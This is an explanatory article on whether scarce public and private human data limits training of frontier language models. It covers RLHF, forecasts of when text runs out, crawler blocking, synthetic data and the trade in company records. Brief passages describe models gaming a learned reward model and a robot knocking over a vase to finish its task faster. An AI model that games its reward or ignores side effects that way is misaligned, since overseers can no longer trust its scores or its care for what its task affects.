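# Private data as a limit on training frontier AI models, and whether sensor and robot data could replace human feedback

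## What do people contribute to training an AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these through training rather than writing the model's knowledge and behavior by hand. During training, the model makes a prediction or attempts a task, and an algorithm measures how far the result fell short and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next attempt. The trained model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, most of which has come from people, directly or indirectly.

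Researchers and companies disagree about whether the supply of human data now limits frontier models, the most capable of their day. The disagreement is largely about private data, meaning data that is not openly available on the web, such as company records, messages and licensed archives. It is also about whether recordings from cameras, sensors and robots could replace some of the writing and ratings that people now provide. The term "human data" is imprecise here because people contribute several quite different things to a model.

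Two disclosures under the European Union's AI Act show the range of what people contribute. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those are the top bands on the form, so the real amounts could be far larger. OpenAI drew on the public web, non-public datasets from other firms, users' conversations in products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources and adds people's preferences between answers, feedback that users send through a thumbs button, employees'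 use of unreleased versions, and physical texts that the company acquired. Neither company gives the share of each source.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. A model that has learned some geography will be better at continuing "the capital of France is", so training it to predict well also pushes it to store facts.

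The fullest account of the later stages comes from open projects. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole development of six models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and four smaller ones on a shared collection of 22 trillion tokens. The team's own pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so even pretraining data is no longer entirely human writing.

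The K2 Team then continued the same next-token training on about another 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens, with much longer documents. Developers call this mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now generally go through such a stage. The version it describes, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses code repositories, commit histories and build logs, plus a small share of records of AI agents at work.

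After pretraining, a model completes text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, straight from pretraining, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, built on the same kind of pretrained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The pretrained model had the fact but had not learned to answer the question and stop.

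Two kinds of further training make that change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which for a chatbot are questions with good answers attached. The algorithm is still next-token prediction, but it usually counts only errors in predicting the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts. Each attempt earns a reward, which is a single number, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has to find that behaviour itself, because a reward doesn't give it the right answer token by token as a demonstration does.

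The reward can come from a model of human judgements, described below, or it can be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a test suite or a known answer. The K2 Team used verifiable rewards to train five specialist versions of its largest model. Each version interacted with an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five versions and finished with another round of demonstrations. The order of training stages varies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by imitation, then reinforcement, then imitation of the model's own best outputs, then reinforcement again.

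### Content, demonstrations and judgements

Content is what people wrote, coded, filmed or recorded for their own reasons, and it makes up most pretraining data. The build logs in NVIDIA's recipe are a clear example, because programmers produced them while getting software to run, without intending to teach a model.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task that the model then learns to do. It may be an answer that a contractor writes for a chatbot to copy, or the movements of a robot arm that a person controls remotely.

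A judgement is a person's verdict on something the model did: a rating, a correction, or a choice between two answers. These judgements make up human-labelled feedback. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

The distinction between content and demonstrations is blurred, and training can use next-token prediction for both. They differ in why they are included. A web page is included because it exists and passed a filter, whereas a demonstration is included because someone judged that it shows how the job should be done.

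Human judgements can teach a model behaviour that people recognise as good but could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback on short video clips. Nobody had to perform the backflip or define it in equations. Judgements are less useful at the start of training, when an agent moves at random and a person's choice between two clips conveys very little. For that reason, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines the two methods. A game-playing agent first learns from demonstrations until it plays reasonably well, then learns from comparisons to improve beyond what imitation achieved. Language model developers use demonstrations and comparisons in much the same order.

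### How human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into a number that an algorithm can maximise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard for language models. The researchers worked at OpenAI with GPT-3, an earlier pretrained model.

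Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then answered the same prompt several times, and a contractor ranked four to nine of the answers from best to worst, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a single score, with higher scores for answers that people tended to prefer. Finally, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, which needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so the reward model scored each new answer.

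The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's answers drifted far from those of the fine-tuned version. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgments, so without a constraint like this, the language model can find answers that score well for reasons no contractor would endorse.

Comparisons do not come with numbers attached, so the reward model needs a rule that links its scores to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

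P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.22), about 82%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

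Training fits the scores to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the contractor picked A and about 1.70 if the contractor picked B. If the contractor picked B, the algorithm shifts the parameters to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they predict the choices best. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference between scores affects the probability. A reward therefore has no natural zero and no meaning outside the comparisons that produced it.

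People are inconsistent, and the formula allows for that by predicting probabilities. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 82% to about 79%. This allowance is reasonable because Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some groups' choices predicted another group's choices about 70% of the time.

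Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter model after this training to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size original. This is good evidence that people's judgements and demonstrations supply something that a bigger pretrained model does not acquire by itself. Ouyang and colleagues specify that the model learns the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not "human values" in general.

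*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward model to compare behaviours but then use it to train an agent. This is also a weakness of the method, because a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well may rank strange ones badly, and reinforcement learning tends to push the agent toward strange ones.

### Clearing a table

Christiano and colleagues opened their paper with the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The robot receives a sensor stream, a continuous record of what its cameras, microphones and touch sensors measure. It is far from obvious how to write a reward as a function of those measurements.

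Suppose a robot finds a glass near the edge of a table. If it was trained on enough footage of objects near edges, it could have a good world model, which is a model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. The world model would predict that a pushed glass slides, tips, falls and breaks. Recordings can supply this knowledge without anyone describing what happens to glasses.

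Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can either sweep everything into a tray in 10 seconds, with a 30% chance of breaking the glass, or lift each item separately in 40 seconds, with a 1% chance. Better recordings would make these four predictions more accurate, but the choice also depends on how bad a broken glass is compared with delay. If a broken glass is as bad as c seconds of delay, sweeping scores −10 − 0.3c and lifting scores −40 − 0.01c, so lifting is better only when c is above about 103. The value of c is a preference. A robot in a kitchen and a robot on a demolition site could need values on opposite sides of that threshold, even if they shared a perfect world model.

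Leaving c out has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is not neutral in any useful sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. An objective that covers only the task implicitly gives no weight to anything else. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratching furniture and bumping into people as examples of things people don't think to mention. Researchers have tried to avoid having to list them all by penalising any change to the environment compared with doing nothing. That might save the vase, but clearing a table also changes the environment, so someone still has to decide which changes are welcome.

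Recordings of people do contain preferences. In footage of waiters, glasses mostly stay upright and arrive whole, so inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, could be used to infer that whole glasses are better. A language model trained on the web can also predict that people dislike broken glass. A developer may therefore need far less explicit feedback than the bare example suggests. But someone still has to decide that the robot should aim for what the people in the footage did, as a developer does by choosing footage of waiters over footage of bar fights. And if a model can predict what people would say about a broken glass, the robot still has to be trained to act on that prediction.

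Comparisons can also supply knowledge. *RENEW* (2026), for example, uses people's comparisons to correct a world model's predictions rather than to set a goal. So the form of a contribution doesn't always show whether it supplies knowledge or preference, though in current practice content supplies mostly knowledge and comparisons supply mostly preference.

### Three things that "replacing human data" can mean

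Replacing human judgements requires another source of reward, such as the K2 Team's verifiers. For the robot, the equivalent would be a grounded reward, which a program computes from measured consequences in the world. For example, the program could lower the score when a microphone picks up breaking glass. People would no longer rate each attempt, but they would still contribute some judgement when designing the check, by choosing which consequence to measure and whether it raises or lowers the score.

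Replacing human demonstrations requires another source of good examples. Lambert says DeepSeek took the initial set of more than 100,000 reasoning examples for R1 from one of its earlier models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, and filtered them heavily. A robot could similarly practise until it found a grip that held, without copying a person.

Replacing content means finding another source of facts about the world, such as synthetic text or video of falling objects. Such a source would not also replace human judgements. A million hours of video of falling glasses would make the 30% and 1% estimates more precise, but it would not provide a value for c. The need for a substitute for content depends first on how much human writing is left to use.

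## Is public human-written text running out?

Public text is finite, and the largest training sets have grown far faster than the web has. The best-known attempt to forecast when developers will run out is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The team first forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. After revising their method, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80% interval for when developers would be using all of it ran from 2026 to 2032.

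"Using all of it" means training a single model on a dataset as large as the whole stock. The next model can learn from the same text, but developers can no longer improve each model by giving it more human writing than the last one had.

### How Epoch counted the text

The count starts with Google's search index, which the team estimated at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text after the formatting code is removed, and a token takes up about four bytes. Because all these numbers are uncertain, the team ran the calculation over the plausible range of each. The median result was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because the number of pages Google indexes is uncertain.

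Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages, and models learn better without it. Researchers have no agreed measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much web text others had discarded to get their best results. One group trained better models on filtered, deduplicated web pages than on hand-picked collections of books and papers. Another got its best model by discarding half of a web dataset that it had already deduplicated. From such results, the team judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in model performance.

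The last adjustment is for repetition, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. The team assumed that repetition makes the stock worth three to five times its size. Taking rough middle values, 20% of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and multiplying by four gives about 400 trillion, which is close to the published estimate of 300 trillion. That estimate therefore represents roughly 100 trillion different tokens of good writing, each used several times.

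These two adjustments also explain why the 2022 forecast was wrong. The team had assumed that good data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Evidence that well-filtered web pages could match curated text raised the estimate fivefold, and evidence on repetition raised it another two to five times. The estimate grew because the researchers changed their view of which text was good enough and how often a model could train on it, not because anyone had found more text. Either view could change again.

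### When demand reaches the stock

A simple version of the forecast starts with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. If the largest training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they reach 300 trillion tokens when 15 × 2.5^t = 300, so t = ln(20) / ln(2.5), or about 3.3 years, which falls in 2027. Epoch's fitted growth rate of 2.4 gives 3.4 years.

A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date by only two and a half years, because demand grows so quickly. The same calculation gives about 2.1 years with 100 trillion tokens and about 4.6 years with 1,000 trillion. The growth of the web hardly matters, since the team estimates it at 0% to 10% a year.

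The assumption that demand keeps growing is much more important. Developers enlarge their datasets mainly because they have more computing power to use, so the team built a second projection from computing budgets. It relies on a well-known finding by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that a fixed budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the best dataset size D for a budget of C operations is

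D = √(20C / 6)

The data required grows with the square root of computing, so four times as much computing requires only twice as much data. For 5 × 10^28 operations, the formula gives about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch expected the largest training runs to use that much computing in 2028, which is also its median estimate for when the stock will be fully used.

Developers often exceed the 20-token rule on purpose. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so a company with many users may accept less efficient training. Researchers call this overtraining, and Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of 10. Epoch calculated that public text would run out sooner, in 2027, if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, and would have run out in 2025 if they had overtrained by a factor of 100.

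### What developers have disclosed since

Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, Epoch's trend of 2.4-fold growth a year would put the largest training sets at 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and about 86 trillion in 2026. The 2025 figure is close to what developers reported that year, with 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and roughly 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

The 2026 figure is much harder to check. The K2 Team's larger collection held 22 trillion tokens, a quarter of what the trend predicts, but the K2 models are not the world's largest. OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion" for GPT-6 Astra could mean 15 trillion or 150 trillion. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models, so nobody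 outside these companies can say whether the trend has held.

Reported dataset sizes have also become a worse measure of how much human writing a model was trained on. Alibaba's count for Qwen3 includes text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Meta's count for Llama 4 includes images and video. The K2 Team generated a large share of its pretraining text. Training sets could therefore keep growing along Epoch's trend line while the amount of human text in them levelled off.

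Stanford HAI also reports that leading researchers have publicly declared the pool of high-quality human text exhausted, which they call "peak data". That seems to conflict with the estimate of 300 trillion tokens, since disclosed datasets contain 40 trillion. Part of the explanation may be that most open datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that Epoch estimates at about 130 trillion tokens. If the same 10% to 40% quality range applies to that archive, only 13 trillion to 52 trillion of its tokens are usable, and the largest disclosed datasets are already in that range. A developer who wants much more has to train on the same text again, generate new text, or collect pages that Common Crawl doesn't have.

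No later Epoch forecast has displaced the 2024 one in the literature, and Stanford HAI still cites its range of 2026 to 2032. The closest thing to a replacement is a broader estimate from August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in which Epoch researchers added images, audio and video to the text. They concluded that developers could have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The range is fiftyfold mostly because the value of the added data was very uncertain. They treated synthetic data separately and said it could raise the figure substantially.

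### Websites are restricting crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to avoid some or all of its pages. A crawler's operator can ignore the request, but the site can also block crawlers that its servers recognise.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind three common training datasets and found that restrictions had risen sharply within a year. By then, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4, a cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl, and about 28% of tokens from its most actively maintained and important sources. Counting tokens therefore understates the loss, because the sites that restrict access tend to be the ones developers most want.

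Cloudflare has made it much easier for website owners to object to AI crawling. The company delivers and protects web pages for other organisations, and more than 20% of web domains use its network, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. In July 2025 it gave customers a one-click switch to block AI bots and a marketplace where they could charge crawlers for access.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a stricter plan to start on 15 September. For new domains, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. It would also stop exempting crawlers that gather pages for both search and AI training, such as Googlebot. A site that blocked training would then block Googlebot too and could disappear from Google's results, which few publishers can risk. The newsletter item *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* described the plan as a move to block all AI training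 bots by default.

Cloudflare's September launch was milder. PPC Land reported that Cloudflare had changed the training option in a post of 21 August. The option now writes a no-training preference into robots.txt and lets cooperating crawlers continue to collect pages for search. In the September announcement, Cloudflare recommends this setting for new sites that carry advertising and a setting that allows training for all other new sites. Cloudflare can still block crawlers that collect only training data, but sites now have to rely on Google, Apple and Microsoft to honour the preference, because their crawlers collect pages for both search and training. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured these opt-outs, while Microsoft's support for them in robots.txt was still pending.

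Cloudflare says that 17% of website owners restrict AI training, while fewer than 1% block search crawlers. If those 17% held an average share of the world's good text, losing it would cut Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens to about 250 trillion, and training would use up the stock two to three months sooner. Losing half of the stock would bring that date forward by only about nine months. These shifts are small because the amount of text used in training is growing so quickly.

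Restrictions on crawling affect recent text more than older text. A new opt-out doesn't remove the copies that developers already hold, so a company that crawled a newspaper's archive in 2022 still has it. But the company can no longer freely collect the newspaper's reporting from 2026, and older text doesn't cover this year's events. Restrictions also favour developers with large existing collections over those starting now.

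### Reading the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth by training models of up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have trained the model equally well:

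D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text. R*, estimated from the experiments at about 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

Four passes over the text means three repeats, so R is 3 and the exponential term is e^(−3/15.4), or about 0.82. That gives D′ = U + 15.4 × 0.177 × U, or about 3.7U, so four passes are worth about 93% as much as one pass over four times as much new text. With 40 passes, R is 39 and the exponential term falls to about 0.08. D′ is then about 15.2U, so the 40 passes are worth only about as much as one pass over 15 times as much new text. Another pass would add only about 8% of the value of a pass over the same amount of new text, and no number of passes can take the total above 16.4U.

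Under this formula, Epoch's adjustment of three to five times corresponds to roughly three to six passes over the data. Epoch did not count the full fifteenfold gain because achieving it would require a very wasteful training run. Developers typically make one to four passes.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with unlimited computing power but limited text. With ordinary settings, adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made their models worse at predicting new text, because the models began to memorise the training text. The usual way to prevent this is weight decay, which continually pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages a model from relying on details of individual documents. They found that the best setting was about 30 times stronger than standard practice. With this change, increasing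 model size kept improving results on the same amount of text.

They gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called an ensemble. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. With everything combined, they estimated that their method could match the baseline with about 5.2 times less data. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so they also trained a single model to imitate one. It was eight times smaller and kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

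A fivefold saving in text would delay the date of full use by about 1.8 years on the simple trend. But the main experiments used 200 million tokens, 1/75,000 of Llama 3's training set. The researchers predict from fitted curves that the saving persists with more data, though nobody has published a test of the full method near frontier scale. The method also uses more computing power to reduce the text needed, so it makes sense only for developers who have more computing power than text to use it on.

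*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary next-token prediction with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in words hidden at random throughout a passage. Each pass hides different words, so the model faces a new exercise even when the passage is the same. The paper found that diffusion models could train on the same text for up to about 100 passes with little loss compared with fresh text. They needed considerably more computing power before they overtook ordinary models, so this method also uses more computing to make up for limited data.

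A developer can also train a larger model on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could give gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. Using up the stock of text would then slow improvement from pretraining gradually rather than stop it in a particular year.

Careful selection of text can also help, though the benefit is easy to overstate. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing better documents. It says the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks, including a 2025 mathematics competition. In the Index's own chart for that competition, however, Olmo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7%.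 The Olmo score also depends on reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it can't show the effect of better pretraining text alone.

### Models trained on other models' text

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. They calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. It is doubtful whether a model can learn anything from this synthetic text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had generated lots of synthetic data for experiments, but that training mainly on a quadrillion synthetic tokens would seem "inefficient" (Fortune, 2024).

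The best-known warning comes from Shumailov and colleagues, first in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and then in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that output and repeated the process for several generations. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text, an effect the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

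Part of the cause is ordinary sampling error. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a rare plant disease, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model after it. Common facts survive much longer than rare ones, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Real models also add errors, which later generations learn as facts.

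This argument depends on each generation discarding the data that came before. In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original human text at every step, and the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. They solved a simple case exactly, in which each model fits a linear formula to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first, which was trained only on real data. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories also got worse when the researchers replaced the data and stayed stable when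 they let it accumulate.

Accumulation is much closer to what happens on the web and inside AI companies. Chatbots add new pages without removing old ones, and developers have no reason to delete their old datasets. The original experiment is therefore better evidence of what would happen if developers lost their human text than of what will happen if they add AI-generated text to it.

Developers add data to improve a model, so avoiding collapse is not enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) analysed a simplified mathematical model of training and found that even 1% synthetic data could stop larger datasets from improving the model further. The result assumes that developers mix in synthetic data without correcting for its flaws, which is a realistic worry for anyone who crawls the web today. Stanford HAI cites a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI systems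 had produced just over half of newly published online content by January 2025. That estimate relies on error-prone detection software, but people who crawl the web have the same difficulty telling machine writing from human writing.

Synthetic data works best when something other than the generating model can check it. A program can test whether generated code runs or whether a proof is valid, and the developer can discard the failures before training. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data. Most essays, histories and news reports have no similar check.

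### Rephrasing human text

For ordinary prose, developers have had more success with rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a human-written document, perhaps as an encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers. Because the facts come from the original document, the model is less likely to invent things than if it wrote from scratch.

The Kimi Team (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rephrasing with repetition while developing its model Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the same Wikipedia-style text correctly answered 23.8% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score was 28.9% when the model instead trained once on each of ten rephrasings of the text. The amount of training text and the underlying facts were about the same, so the varied wording seems to have helped the model store facts in a form it could use later.

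*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published comparison of synthetic and web text, with more than 1,000 models trained. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Models trained on textbooks that another model had written from scratch did worse on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. Rephrased text showed no such damage at the scales tested. But each model learned from only one round of synthetic text, so the results don't rule out harm that builds up over many rounds.

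Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. It finds that mixing synthetic and real data speeds up training but doesn't produce a better final model than real data would, and that models trained entirely on synthetic text have matched those trained on real text only at much smaller sizes. The K2 Team generated 10 trillion tokens, which shows that developers in 2026 consider synthetic text worth producing in bulk. It doesn't show whether synthetic text can fully replace human text, because the team didn't train a matching model on the same quantity of new human text, and such a comparison may no longer be possible at that scale.

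Repetition and rephrasing get more out of documents a developer already has, but neither can supply an unpublished measurement or an account of an event that happened after the crawl. For those, a developer needs new documents, and Stanford HAI reports that many firms have turned to proprietary sources, such as the *New York Times* articles that Amazon licensed in May 2025.

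## What private data is for sale, and who is buying it?

Most of what people write and record never reaches the public web. Companies keep their emails, sales records and customer complaints private, and hospitals do the same with patients' notes. AI developers have started paying for some of this material, but they can buy only a small part of it because most owners have good reasons not to sell.

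### How much private data exists

The boldest estimate is in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay by Trask and Strahm for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They put the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes at 6 terabytes per trillion tokens. The world's digitised data is therefore about a billion times larger than that training set, rather than the million times in the title, and the essay uses both figures.

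Both ratios are poor guides to how much text is left, because video takes up far more space than writing. Divided equally among 8 billion people, 180 zettabytes is 22.5 terabytes each. A person typing eight hours a day at the speed in Epoch's calculation would need about 600,000 years to fill that. So nearly all of the 180 zettabytes must be something other than original human writing, such as video, machine logs and copies of other files. Trask and Strahm don't estimate how much of it is text, or how much of it anyone keeps.

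The archive of bankrupt Spirit Airlines allows a rough check. Most reports say it contains about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. If emails average 200 tokens and chat messages average 20, the archive holds 30 billion tokens. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) says the emails came from 91,000 accounts, so each account would hold about 330,000 tokens. A billion such accounts worldwide would hold 330 trillion tokens, somewhat less than the 510 trillion that Epoch estimated for Google's search index.

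Infobae also gives a much higher count of 1.9 billion emails, citing a summary of the court file by the travel publication Skift. That would make the worldwide total about 4,300 trillion tokens, or eight times the index. The message lengths and the billion accounts are guesses, and the estimate leaves out documents, medical notes and private messages. Even so, the estimate suggests that private office text could exceed public text by a factor closer to ten than to a million.

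Trask and Strahm also argue that private records are better than web pages, because organisations rely on them and so correct their errors. This is plausible for a bank's ledger or a supplier's stock list, but much less so for chat messages, which people rarely go back to correct.

Trask and Strahm are more persuasive on why so little of this data reaches developers. A company that sells data sells a copy, which the buyer can copy again to compete with the seller. The buyer can also use the same records for many purposes that the price did not cover. Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control, under which data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data may support, and could charge for each use. One way to do this is to train a separate part of the model on each owner's data. Another is to keep documents in a database that the owner controls and let the model look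 them up when it answers. They say the components exist but someone still has to assemble them, and they want the US government to pay for that work. Until then, sellers who hand over a copy have to rely on a contract to limit what the buyer does with it.

### Publishers, books and conversations

Publishers sell licences to their articles. Willison (2025) relayed an Adweek report that OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith about $16 million a year for content. The figure comes from the parent company's financial documents. It is about 1% of Dotdash Meredith's revenue, which was on course to exceed $1.5 billion in 2024, but nearly all of the payment is profit because the company was producing the articles anyway. A licence also gives an AI developer new articles each year, which websites increasingly block crawlers from collecting.

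Developers can buy books without negotiating with a publisher. The leading ruling came in Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit brought by authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that training a language model on books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut them up and scan them, because each scan replaced a copy it had paid for.

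Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that fair use did not cover that library, even if the company later trained on some of the books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A used paperback costs a few dollars, so developers now have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and another judge could decide that training itself requires a licence.

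Some developers appear to be buying books in bulk. Willison (2026) relayed a 404 Media investigation in which a bookseller hid an Apple tracking tag in one book from a very large order, and the book arrived at an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon workers said in online forums that the building destroys large numbers of books by scanning them. The tag does not show what Amazon does with the scans.

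AI companies don't have to buy conversations with their own chatbots, since users supply them. They can also record their own staff, as Meta did when it logged employees' keystrokes for AI training, a programme it later suspended. Keystroke logs are valuable because they record how a person does a task on a computer, including false starts that don't appear in the finished document. Logging keystrokes also raises a problem of consent, since employees may find it hard to refuse their employer.

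### The trade in company records

Many companies have years of emails, manuals and customer records, which Micro1, a Californian supplier of training data, wants to buy. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reported in October that Micro1 would spend $1 billion over 12 months, with money from Citi and the lender Hercules Capital. Micro1 is looking for written procedures, customer records, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. It advertises more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. Sellers must have more than 30 employees and records in English. They keep ownership of the originals and can review samples before Micro1 uses the data.

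The plan is much larger than the business Micro1 has described so far. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) cites a court filing in which the company said it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days. At that pace it would complete about 400 in a year and would have to average $2.5 million per deal to spend $1 billion. Its top advertised price starts at $1 million. Micro1 would therefore have to buy much faster or pay much more than its advertised minimums to spend the full amount. The filing did not include the prices or the names of the sellers and the AI companies that bought the data from Micro1.

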